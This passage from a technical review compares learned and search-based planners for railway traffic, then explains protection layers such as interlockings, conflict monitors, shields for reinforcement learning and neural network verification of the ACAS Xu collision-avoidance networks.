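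After a breakdown, the program can fall back on Andreica's principle of keeping the planned order. But on the passing loop, if train 1 was due to go first and fails at A, keeping the order would make train 2 wait in the loop for no reason. The program therefore also replans the trains that were due to follow the failed one over the same switches and crossings, as far as its 10 seconds allow.

The simplest version, prioritised planning plus the fixed order, scored 282.6, about a third more than the best learned entry. The remaining 15 points came from a faster path search, the repeated improvements, replanning after breakdowns, and planning some trains only once others were moving. The program passed the best learned score after 15 minutes of its eight hours. On one map it brought all 3,256 trains to their destinations in 704 seconds, including simulator time.

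The learned entries were not purely learned either. All three teams in the table limited the number of trains on the map at once, and none used its policy to make decisions on plain track. MARMot-Lab-NUS wrote a traffic-light rule that admitted one train at a time to each cluster of switches. JBR_HSE trained a separate network to predict whether a train would arrive, and at first let trains depart only if the predicted chance exceeded 92%. Its reward gave a train 10 points for arriving and subtracted 5 for a deadlock, whereas the Magdeburg reward has no deadlock penalty. In JBR_HSE's experiments, letting nearby trains exchange messages helped more than any other change to the training method.

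Search also outperformed learned planners in the organisers' own earlier experiments. Mohanty and colleagues trained planners for only five trains on a map of 25 by 25 cells, and most of them brought between 71% and 86% of trains to their destinations. A search program from the 2019 competition brought 100% of trains to their destinations on such maps. The planner that reached 86% took a quarter of its training examples from that program.

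A third competition added trains of different speeds and scheduled time windows. An extension of the 2020 search program won again, according to *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines* (2023).

### Newer learned planners

Castagna and colleagues report the first result in this group that favours learning in dense traffic. They tested their planner, which has separate networks for departures and routes, at five traffic levels from 7 to 80 trains, with 50 episodes at each level. Prioritised planning got the most trains to their destinations with 7 or 10 trains, but the learned planner did better than every other method from 20 trains upwards. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and at most 5% were stuck in deadlocks. Many of the others never departed.

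Half the trains arrived, compared with 98.6% in 2020, but the two figures come from different tests. The new maps measured about 35 by 30 cells and held 80 trains, around 64 of which were due to be running at the same time.

The rerun of prioritised planning is harder to interpret. Castagna and colleagues attribute its weak results to running every train at the same constant speed, when its designers had developed it for trains of different speeds. Yet trains in the 2020 competition also moved at one constant speed. The rerun program also ran into deadlocks, which the 2020 winner's rule of keeping the planned order should have prevented. The tested version may have lacked that rule, or the rule may not have worked as intended in the newer setting. Either would make the learned planner's lead look larger than it is. Running the complete 2020 program, or the later version that handles different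 speeds, on the same 50 episodes would show whether the lead holds.

There are fewer comparisons on real timetables. *Reinforcement learning for train timetable rescheduling under perturbation* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned planner on a Chinese high-speed corridor. Like Deutsche Bahn's planner, this planner estimates the value of each action. A separate module detects and avoids conflicts, so the neural network does not have to learn the safety constraints. The planner produced better plans than handcrafted rules, the only comparison mentioned in the abstract.

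The abstract also reports promising generalisation, but only to disruptions with the same location and either the same start time or the same duration as the training cases. Handling a longer closure at the same station is a useful test, but a much easier one than handling a closure somewhere else.

### Learning inside an optimiser

Several groups now split the problem between a learned policy and a solver. In a program such as the one for the passing loop, the hard part is choosing z, which sets the order of trains. Once z is fixed, a solver finds the best times almost instantly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Reinforcement Learning and Optimization for Railway Timetable Rescheduling*, let a learned policy choose the whole-number variables and leave the times to linear programming. They report lower passenger delays and shorter solution times than their baseline. If the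 policy picks the wrong z, the solver still returns a plan that satisfies every constraint, but the plan is only the best one for that order of trains.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Passenger-Oriented Train Rescheduling with Flexible Train Composition* (Liu, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most informative comparisons of this design so far, using three Beijing metro lines with 45 stations and real passenger numbers. Every four minutes, the planner chooses how many units each train has, which units it uses and when it runs, to limit both passenger waiting and energy use. Neural networks trained on a solver's answers choose the integer variables, and linear programming solves for the rest.

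All methods had the same 240-second time limit. The gap is the extra cost of a method's plan relative to the plan from an exact solver, which was given 600 seconds and a good starting plan. The table shows runs of 30 consecutive decisions.

| Method | Mean time | Longest time | Mean gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer linear program | 6.83 s | 240 s | 0.5% | 21% |
| Learning plus linear program | 0.15 s | 0.31 s | 5.5% | 127% |

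The hybrid was about 45 times faster on average and always took less than a second, but its plans had higher costs, in the worst case more than double that of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues call the optimiser unsuitable for real use because it sometimes ran for the full 240 seconds. That seems too strong for this test, since the next decision wasn't due for four minutes and the optimiser had a usable plan every time. A dispatcher who needs an answer in ten seconds might reasonably prefer the hybrid.

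Another approach keeps the whole search exact and uses learning only to direct it. *Graph learning-assisted logic-based Benders decomposition for distributionally robust in-station train rescheduling* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this for a station with five tracks, one of which may be closed for an unknown time. One part of the algorithm proposes routes and another works out the best times for them. The results become new constraints on the first part, ruling out routes that cannot be good enough.

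The algorithm can strengthen its bound by solving a small side problem for one piece of track at a time. The station has 45 pieces and there is time for only two in each round, so a neural network estimates which side problems would raise the bound most per second of computing. A bad estimate wastes time but does not make any bound invalid.

With 5 seconds for each replanning call, the algorithm averaged 61.1 minutes of total delay over 28 test cases. Tabu search, which improves a plan step by step and avoids undoing recent changes, averaged 73.3 minutes with almost the same computing time. The 17% improvement is for the whole algorithm, and the network may contribute little of it. With that experiment's settings, the algorithm ranks the pieces of track mainly by a hand-written measure of how many trains would use them, and uses the network only to break ties. Ties could be common, since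 neighbouring pieces often carry the same trains, but most of the gain probably comes from the decomposition.

*A Novel Hybrid Heuristic–Reinforcement Learning Optimization Approach* (Zhao and Geunes, 2026) combines hand-written rules with Q-learning to plan wagon moves in freight yards. The rules first group wagons with the same destination and simplify the layout, and Q-learning then chooses the moves within this smaller problem. Zhao and Geunes compared the results with those of a mixed-integer model and describe the gaps between them as acceptable.

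### Whether optimisation is too slow

In the worst case, optimisation time grows exponentially with the number of trains, and no known method avoids this on every instance. Researchers often cite this growth to justify learned planners. Castagna and colleagues, for example, give it as the reason why most dispatching still depends on people. But a solver does not try every order of trains, because its bounds let it rule out most of them without trying each one.

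Kieu and colleagues tested commercial solvers on 72 instances from Norway's Bergen Line, which is busy and has long single-track sections. The larger instances had 25 to 30 trains. When the objective was weighted minutes of delay, Gurobi found a plan and proved it optimal in 67 cases, taking 0.76 seconds on average. CPLEX did so in all 72 within the two-minute limit. The trains' routes were fixed, and allowing other routes would make the problem harder. Even so, these results make Deutsche Bahn's figure of over an hour for 35 trains hard to accept without knowing the method used.

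The number of trains also predicted solution time poorly. When delays were counted in coarse steps, Gurobi needed 0.17 seconds for one of the larger instances and 107 seconds for another. It ran out of time on two more that CPLEX solved. An operator could reasonably worry about this variation, perhaps more than about average speed.

Whether an optimiser has a workable plan at the time limit depends on the model. In the five cases that Gurobi did not prove optimal with weighted minutes, it still had a workable plan, with an average gap of 25%. CPLEX, using a different model that divides time into small intervals with a binary variable for each, solved 23 cases and returned no plan for the other 49. Validation should therefore test whether the optimiser can return a plan when time runs out.

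In the Beijing study, the apparent benefit of learning depended heavily on the model used for comparison. An exact model with a nonlinear description of waiting passengers took 240 seconds on average for a single decision, while the hybrid took 0.13 seconds, making it about 1,800 times faster. A linear approximation of the same model took 8.8 seconds, which reduces the hybrid's advantage to 67 times, with an average gap of only 0.5%.

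An optimiser can be fast without any learning if it does not have to prove the quality of its solutions, as the Flatland winner showed. A learned planner does not provide that proof either, so its speed should be compared with that of such a search as well as that of an exact solver. On present evidence, learning offers very short and predictable times for a single decision. The exponential growth in exact solvers' running time does not by itself establish that a railway needs learning.

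### What a fair comparison needs

The published comparisons vary most in the strength of the rival.

| Study | Learned part | Strongest rival without learning | Same time limit | Better plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, Magdeburg | All decisions | Greedy rule | No optimiser tested | Learned planner |
| Zhang, Meng and colleagues | Choice of actions | Handcrafted rules | Not given in the abstract | Learned planner |
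| Castagna and colleagues | Departures and routes | Prioritised planning, rerun | Time not among the measures | Search up to 10 trains, learned planner from 20 |
| Laurent and colleagues | Most decisions | Search program built for the task | Yes | Search |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole-number variables | Mixed-integer program | Yes | Optimiser |
| Li, Long and colleagues | Order of side problems | Tabu search | Yes | Hybrid |

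The learned planners that make most or all of the decisions themselves look best when compared with simple rules. They lost the one contest in which specialists had tuned a search program for the same task and limits. Six studies are too few to prove a pattern, and a learned planner may yet win such a contest.

Every planner in a comparison should have the same information. Li, Long and colleagues gave all their methods the same predictions of when the closed track would reopen. In a separate test on six cases, progress reports from the repair site cut delay by about 22%, more than the 17% difference between their algorithm and tabu search. A planner with better forecasts could therefore easily beat one with a better method. Each planner should also optimise what the test measures. A search that minimises travel time is at a disadvantage if the test counts arrivals, though adding a constraint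 or changing the objective might remove that disadvantage.

Comparing planners at equal time means giving them the same time limit on similar hardware, with programs of similar quality. Andreica wrote his first version in Python, found it far too slow, and moved nearly everything to C++. A timing test would have shown a large difference between the two versions, even though they implemented the same idea.

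The comparison should also include training time. For the Beijing hybrid, producing the solved examples took 60 processor cores for 24 hours, and training and tuning took 144 cores for another 24, a total of 4,896 core-hours. If the optimiser and the hybrid each use one core, the hybrid saves 6.7 seconds per decision. It would need about 2.6 million decisions, or 20 years of replanning every four minutes, to save as much computing time as its preparation used. Computing is cheap enough that this would not rule out the hybrid, whose purpose is a quick answer. But the railway might have to repeat the preparation after each major change to its lines or timetable, and it needs a working optimiser to produce the examples.

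A comparison also has to count plans that break a constraint. In the Beijing tests of single decisions, the hybrid's average gap was 0.2%, but this excluded the 1.45% of cases in which the networks found no permissible choice. If such failures were independent, about a third of runs of 30 decisions would contain at least one. Liu and colleagues added a simple rule that takes over in these cases, and all the resulting plans were workable. The average gap in the longer runs was 5.5%, and they attribute the loss of quality to that rule.

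Comparisons should report worst cases as well as averages, for both solution time and plan quality. The Beijing optimiser usually produced a plan within seconds but sometimes took four minutes, while the hybrid was always quick but occasionally produced a plan at more than twice the yardstick's cost. A railway that can check a plan's cost before using it could run both, adopt the hybrid's plan immediately, and replace it if the optimiser finds a much better one before the trains have to move.

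## Protection systems that block unsafe commands

Checking a plan's cost before using it protects only the plan's quality. To prevent collisions, a railway relies on a protection layer, an independent system that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from any planner. The same layer can work with a dispatcher, a classical optimiser or a learned planner because it uses only the commands and the state of the network. Its value depends on where it sits between the plan and the vehicle, and on how accurate its information is.

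### From the planner to the signal

Suppose a planner for the passing loop decides to send train 1 from A to the loop, L. On a line with modern signalling, the decision reaches the train in five steps:

1. The planner sends the interlocking a request for a route from A to one of the loop's two tracks.
2. The interlocking checks that the route is empty and that no conflicting route is set.
3. It moves the points, confirms their position and locks them.
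4. It clears the signal at A, or sends the train permission to run as far as a stated point.
5. The driver or automatic driving system sets off, and protection equipment on board applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time.

If train 2 were still on the half of the line next to A, the request would fail at step 2 and the signal would stay red.

Deutsche Bahn designed its learned planner to work with a separate protection system. Schneider and colleagues describe how the planner will send requests for points and movement permissions to a digital interlocking, the Advanced Protection System, which alone is responsible for preventing collisions. The planner still has to follow the interlocking's rules, since a schedule full of refused requests would be useless. The planner's training simulator can therefore run different versions of the safety logic, so that developers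 can train the planner under the rules that will apply in service.

### Conflict monitors at road junctions

At a road junction, a controller in a roadside cabinet switches the lights, and a higher-level planner chooses their timing. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the regional council for the Kansas City area, the controller usually follows a schedule of timing plans, but operators can select another plan after an accident. In more advanced systems, a computer makes such decisions using vehicle detector data.

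The conflict monitor is separate hardware that overrides the controller if it detects an unsafe condition, such as green lights for two crossing streams of traffic. A patent on uspto.report describes a version that takes its readings directly from the light sources. Unlike an interlocking, which checks a command before carrying it out, a conflict monitor checks the result. It can therefore catch a wiring fault as well as a bad command, but only after the conflicting signals have appeared.

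The monitor responds drastically to a malfunction, switching the signals to flashing. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department, recommends flashing red in every direction. The change can come at any moment, according to FDOT's *Chapter 3 Signals*, the equivalent guidance from Florida, and the lights keep flashing until a technician fixes the problem, according to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*. A planner that controlled the lights directly and tripped the monitor once a week would be safe in a narrow sense, but no city would keep it. It makes more sense to let the planner choose only timings that the controller can carry out without a conflict.

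Monitors don't detect every hazard. Jefferson County mentions signal heads that a crash or strong wind has turned towards the wrong road. The circuits would still be working correctly, so a monitor that checks only the circuits would find no conflict. Also, not every signal has a monitor. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) allows highway agencies to rely on other means in some cases, such as a flagger who operates a temporary signal by hand and can step in if it malfunctions.

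### Run-time assurance

Engineers can build the same kind of protection around a single controller. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified controller takes over from a complex one before the complex one can cause harm. The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because even a perfect backup can't prevent an accident if it takes over too late.

For a train approaching a point that it must not pass, the complex controller can keep driving as long as

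vτ + v²/(2b) < D

where D is the distance to that point, τ is the time before the brakes take effect, including the wait for the next check, v is the highest speed the train could reach in that time, and b is the deceleration that the brakes provide. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with τ = 2 seconds and b = 0.8 m/s², the left-hand side is 40 + 250 = 290 metres. Above 290 metres, a neural network can choose any speed up to 72 km/h. At 290 metres, the brakes take over. The engineers have to verify the braking calculation, the measurements it uses and the brakes, but not the network.

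*Smart Train Operation Algorithms based on Expert Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies such a rule to learned train driving. The program calculates a safe speed for the train's current position, corrected for delay and friction, and the train must start braking as soon as it reaches that speed.

### Safe states, allowed actions and replacements

A shield generalises this idea from braking to any rule about what must never happen. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. In slightly simplified notation, let Next(s, a) be the set of all states that the model considers possible after action a in state s. A shield then has three parts:

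| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Safe states W | The largest set of states that contains no forbidden state and in which every state s has at least one action a with Next(s, a) ⊆ W |
| Allowed actions A(s) | All actions a with Next(s, a) ⊆ W |
| Action carried out | The planner's choice if it is in A(s), otherwise a replacement from A(s) |

To find W, the algorithm starts with every state that is not forbidden. It deletes any state in which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. In each state that is left, at least one action keeps the system safe, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

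This procedure detects danger early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second can flow in, and once the valve opens it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the level could rise by six litres before the valve may close again. Similarly, a train travelling at 72 km/h with the brakes described above is already outside W when it is 200 metres from an occupied section, even though it has not yet hit anything.

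When the shield blocks the planner's choice, it must pick a replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues use a fixed allowed action, or let the planner rank its choices and take the highest-ranked safe one. If the planner estimates Q values, as Deutsche Bahn's does, the shield can take the allowed action with the highest estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach. For a train standing at a signal, the replacement is easy because staying there is always allowed.

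Under the strict definition, no moving train is ever in a safe state if the model includes even a tiny chance that the brakes fail completely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore describes shields that allow an action if its risk is below a threshold, or close enough to the risk of the safest action available. Using such a shield requires someone to choose the threshold and defend that choice.

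### Masking in training and filtering in operation

Developers can apply a shield before or after the planner chooses. Masking removes the forbidden actions before the planner chooses, so it can pick only from the allowed set A(s). Suppose a policy would proceed with probability 0.6, slow down with 0.3 and stop with 0.1. If proceeding is forbidden, the formula in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. If no action is left, a default policy takes over.

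A mask saves training time because the policy does not try actions in simulation that the protection layer would refuse. However, the policy gains no experience of those actions, so training will not have discouraged it from choosing them if engineers later remove the mask or connect the policy to an interlocking with different rules.

A filter lets the planner choose freely and then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It works with a policy that was trained without a shield, so an operator could add a filter to a planner bought from a supplier. But replacements can lead the policy into situations that never came up in training. For instance, the filter may stop a train at a point on an open line where the policy never stopped during training.

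If the filter is also active during training, developers have to decide what the policy should learn from a replaced action. Suppose the policy chooses to accelerate, the filter brakes instead, and the train arrives on time. Crediting acceleration with the good result teaches the policy to keep making a choice that depends on the filter. Penalising acceleration discourages it, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the filter has to stay on after training in both cases. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the value estimate on the action the filter carried out, and separately penalises the policy for proposing unsafe actions, so that the filter has less to correct as training goes on.

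### Tests on learned train driving

Most published railway tests of such filters involve learned controllers that drive one train, a much smaller task than planning traffic. Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes one such controller by Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake, whose paper appeared in IEEE Access in March 2026. The controller first learns from examples of expert driving and then by trial and error. Its safety filter overrides commands that would break a speed limit or leave the train unable to brake in time.

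Lyu and Miyatake simulated runs of about two kilometres between stations, with gradients, changing speed limits and required arrival times. The controller learned faster than four standard learning methods, and its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum. The university credits the filter with helping in unfamiliar situations but does not report how often it intervened, so it is unclear how much the controller relied on it.

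A Chinese project placed a shield after a learned speed controller and counted the shield's interventions. The project is described in *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025), but the detailed figures here are from an earlier version, *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023), which simulated eight sections of Chengdu's Line 17 in both directions. When the controller proposes an unsafe command, the program simulates several safe alternatives a few steps ahead and takes the one with the highest expected reward. An additional network learns by imitating the best complete runs, including the corrected commands.

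The trains never exceeded the speed limit. The table gives the average number of corrections per run after training, from the best to the worst of the 16 cases.

| Learning algorithm | Shield only | Shield, search and additional network |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 18 to 104 | 0 to 0.34 |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient | 19 to 136 | 0.2 to 27 |

With the shield alone, both controllers relied on it constantly. The full method nearly eliminated this reliance with soft actor-critic. Its results with the other algorithm were less consistent, and in one case the average number of corrections fell only from 18.8 to 18.6.

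Safe runs were not always punctual. Zhao allowed a margin of 30 seconds around the scheduled running time, but in five of the 32 combinations of algorithm, section and direction, the average run was late by more than that. The worst average was 136 seconds for a run scheduled to take 86. The trains also used less energy than in the real operating data, but slower running would explain part of the saving. The simulated totals also subtract energy recovered in braking, while the real figures do not.

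Zhao then took controllers trained on one section and ran them on the other seven. One needed 38 corrections and took 1,147 seconds over a run that should take 276. Another needed no corrections but took 391 seconds instead of 204. The number of corrections therefore does not measure how well a controller performs.

As a check, Zhao replaced the network's output with constant full acceleration. On one section, this controller needed 102 corrections in at most 146 steps. Zhao points out that even such a controller may complete its run, because the shield and search slow the train whenever it would go too fast. With a good shield, the safety record alone may therefore not show that a controller has stopped working.

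### Four trains that cannot move

For a traffic planner, the more serious limit is that a protection layer can approve every movement and still let traffic stop. In the earlier example, three trains were enough to block the passing loop. A version of that example with four trains shows how the interlocking responds to each request. Trains 1 and 3 run from A to B, trains 2 and 4 run from B to A, and trains 1 and 2 stop at the loop for two minutes.

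| Minute | Request | State of the track | Interlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Train 1 to leave A, train 2 to leave B | Both halves of the line are empty | Permits both |
| 10 | Trains 1 and 2 to enter the loop | Both loop tracks are empty | Permits both |
| 11 | Train 3 to leave A, train 4 to leave B | Both halves are empty again | Permits both |
| 12 | Train 1 to leave for B, train 2 to leave for A | Train 4 is on one half, train 3 on the other | Refuses both |
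| 21 | Trains 3 and 4 to enter the loop | Trains 1 and 2 fill it | Refuses both |

Train 1 is waiting for train 4 to clear the line, train 4 is waiting for a loop track, and trains 2 and 3 are stuck in the same way. The interlocking has worked correctly, yet no train can move forward until someone backs train 3 into A or train 4 into B.

A shield that only prevents collisions would do no better. A state is safe under such a shield if some action from it keeps the trains apart forever, and four stationary trains meet that condition. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield "cannot deadlock", but they mean that it always leaves at least one action available, which in this case is to stay put.

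Shields of this kind enforce only requirements whose violation a finite recording can prove. "Two trains never enter the same half" is such a requirement, because a recording of a collision proves that the system broke it. The shields don't enforce "every train eventually arrives", because the trains might still arrive after any recording ends.

Engineers can fix this by adding the deadlocked state to the forbidden states. The shield then works backwards from that state to find the commands that lead to it. With trains 1 and 2 in the loop and train 3 on its way from A, sending train 4 would deadlock all four, so the shield holds train 4 at B for roughly ten minutes. Train 1 leaves for B, train 3 takes its place in the loop, and train 2 leaves for A.

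This is easy with four trains and a single loop, but a real network has far too many states. The water tank model had 602 states, while 41 trains on the 894 tracks of the Magdeburg test network can be arranged in up to 894^41 ways, or about 10^121, even without counting speeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* reduces the work by looking only a limited number of steps ahead and by treating each of the other moving agents separately. These shortcuts work better for collisions, which usually involve two vehicles and develop quickly, than for deadlocks, which can involve many trains and begin with a departure half an hour earlier.

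Avoiding deadlock therefore still depends mostly on the planner, and the trained planners described earlier did not always avoid it. A simple rule, such as never sending trains towards a full loop from both ends, can prevent deadlock at a known trouble spot. Every such rule also excludes some good plans, so it needs testing for delay as well as deadlock.

### Wrong models and frequent interventions

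A shield's guarantee holds only if its model allows for everything that can really happen. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the mathematics by counting any case where the environment does something impossible under the model as a success for the shield. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that happens after that point.

In the braking example, the backup controller took control 290 metres before the stopping point, based on an assumed deceleration of 0.8 m/s². If wet leaves on the rails reduce the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the train needs 440 metres and overruns by 150 metres. Position errors have a similar effect: a train that is 60 metres ahead of its estimated position will stop 60 metres too far along the track. Such errors could matter more under the moving-block logic that Deutsche Bahn wants, which allocates track according to each train's position instead of in fixed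 sections.

Engineers can assume worst-case braking, but this reduces capacity. If the system always assumed a braking rate of 0.5 m/s², a train with good brakes would start braking 150 metres earlier than necessary on every approach. Learning the model from data doesn't remove the problem. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* warns that an inaccurate shield can discard the best safe actions, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports trade-offs between staying safe and exploring enough to improve the model.

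Even a correct protection layer can ruin a plan if it intervenes often. Suppose a planner sends train 2 through the loop first because it expects the half next to A to be free at minute 10. If a maintenance vehicle is still there and the interlocking refuses the route until minute 18, train 2 reaches A at minute 28 and train 1 cannot start before then. Sending train 1 first would now also cause a delay, since it needs the same track. If the planner receives only a refusal, without the reason or an expected end time, it may keep repeating the request or base its next plan on the same wrong assumption.

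Automatic driving systems try to avoid interventions by staying within the limits. *Driving the future of autonomous train operation* (2025) describes a function that computes the highest speed a train can reach without triggering an intervention by the European Train Control System. A traffic planner could similarly check its requests against a copy of the interlocking's rules before sending them. This would save time, but the real interlocking would still have to make the final check because the copy could be out of date.

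Operators should count refused and replaced commands during testing and measure the delay each one causes. They should also test the planner with the protection layer switched on, because a planner that performs well alone may perform badly when the layer changes its commands.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic control has no equivalent of the railway interlocking to block an unsafe instruction. The read-back catches an instruction that the crew misheard, but a clearly spoken instruction to climb into another aircraft's path would pass this check. Only ground alerts and on-board equipment could then catch the mistake.

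Developers could put a software filter between a planner and the radio, but it would be harder to build than a railway shield. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so no replacement action is always safe. The filter would have to find a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft clear of all others, based on predictions of wind, climb rates and crew response times.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level, 40 nautical miles apart, each covering eight nautical miles a minute. They will be five nautical miles apart in about 131 seconds. If one can climb at 1,500 feet a minute, it gains the required 1,000 feet in 40 seconds, which leaves 91 seconds to choose the instruction, transmit it and start the climb. If that aircraft is heavy and can climb at only 500 feet a minute, the climb takes two minutes, which leaves 11 seconds. A filter that used the faster climb rate would classify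 the situation as safe for 80 seconds after it had become unsafe.

The fail-safe technique that British trainees learn avoids much of this dependence, because their clearances remain safe even if they say nothing more. A filter could enforce it by rejecting any clearance that needs a later correction. In busy airspace, this would block some useful clearances. The filter would also still rely on predicted flight paths, and if these came from the same radar data and software as the planner's, an error in the data or software could affect both systems.

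## Proving properties of a trained network

A protection layer checks a planner's commands one at a time while it is running. Engineers can also analyse a neural network before anyone uses it, and prove that it will never give certain commands. Such proofs would be especially useful in air traffic control, where no interlocking stands between a bad instruction and the aircraft. The field that develops them, neural network verification, makes claims of this form:

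for every input x in a region X, the output N(x) satisfies a condition P

For the passing loop, X could be every delay to train 1 from 0 to 8 minutes, and P could be "hold train 2". Testing the network at each whole minute would check only nine delays, whereas a proof would cover every delay in the region. The proof would not cover a delay of 8.1 minutes or account for errors in measuring the delay, and it would not show that holding train 2 is the right decision.

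Most verification programs, or verifiers, search for a counterexample, an input in X for which P fails. They either find one, show that none exists, or stop without an answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the two usual standards for a verifier. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if the verifier reports this whenever the property holds. An incomplete verifier is inconvenient because it leaves some questions open, but an unsound one can approve a faulty network.

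### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer, passes on the result if it is positive, and otherwise returns zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Suppose a tiny network takes the delay d and computes the score

ReLU(15 − d) − ReLU(d − 5)

where a positive score means "hold the other train". To prove that the score is positive for every d from 0 to 8, a verifier can carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network step by step. These are interval bounds.

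| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 − d | 7 | 15 |
| ReLU(15 − d) | 7 | 15 |
| d − 5 | −5 | 3 |
| ReLU(d − 5) | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 7 − 3 = 4 | 15 − 0 = 15 |

The score cannot fall below 4, which proves the property. If the engineer extends the region to 12 minutes, the lower bound drops to −4, and d = 12 is a real counterexample with exactly that score. The mistake is in the property rather than the network, because letting the other train through is the better plan once the delay exceeds ten minutes.

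Interval bounds fail on an even simpler network, with the score

ReLU(d + 2) − ReLU(d)

This score is 2 for every d from 0 to 8. But the first unit ranges from 2 to 10 and the second from 0 to 8, so the bounds on their difference are 2 − 8 = −6 and 10 − 0 = 10. The lower bound is too low to prove anything because it combines the first unit's value at d = 0 with the second unit's value at d = 8, and d cannot have both values at once.

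A verifier can fix this by keeping track of the shared input. Both units receive only non-negative numbers in this region and pass them on unchanged, so the score is (d + 2) − d = 2. Tracking the input is harder when a unit's input can have either sign, as d − 5 does in the first network. The verifier then bounds the unit's output between two straight lines. For d from 0 to 8, ReLU(d − 5) lies between 0 and 3d/8, so the first network's score is at least 15 − d − 3d/8, which is smallest at d = 8, where it equals 4.

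Splitting the region also works. On a piece that is w minutes wide, the interval bounds for the second network are 2 − w and 2 + w. Four pieces of 2 minutes give a lower bound of 0, which isn't quite enough, but five pieces of 1.6 minutes give 0.4 and complete the proof. The computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs, since cutting each of five inputs into five parts produces 3,125 pieces.

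A verifier can instead split the problem into two cases, according to whether a unit returns zero. In the first network, the score is 15 − d when the second unit returns zero (d up to 5) and 20 − 2d when it doesn't. Each case is a simple linear problem, and the minimum scores are 10 and 4. As with the order of two trains, each either-or choice can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so a practical verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without examining each one.

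### From a collision avoidance table to 45 networks

Researchers have tried most of this field's methods on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers computed the original policy by dynamic programming, working backwards from the possible ends of an encounter. The score of each piece of advice is its immediate penalty plus the expected penalty from then on if the best advice follows. These scores resemble the Q values in Deutsche Bahn's learned planner, except that lower is better and the developers calculated them from a model of encounters instead of estimating them by trial and error.

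The resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current avionics, so the developers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation and need less than 3 megabytes. ACAS Xu's networks are thus a learned policy, but they were trained to imitate an optimised table, without reinforcement learning.

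The system uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five kinds of previous advice. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It returns a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

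Replacing the table with a network created a new problem for certification. An engineer can list every entry of a table, but a network also produces outputs for inputs between the points on which it was trained. The 1.5 million simulated encounters used to test the system cannot show that all of those outputs are acceptable.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The verifier extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU constraint temporarily, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units often tightened the bounds enough that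 the rest did not need splitting.

Avoiding splits made Reluplex much faster. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It then checked ten properties that were more realistic.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time for finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
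| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
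| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | None |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed an error in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they can still advise a turn when the intruder is distant if their last advice was a turn. The property did not account for this bias.

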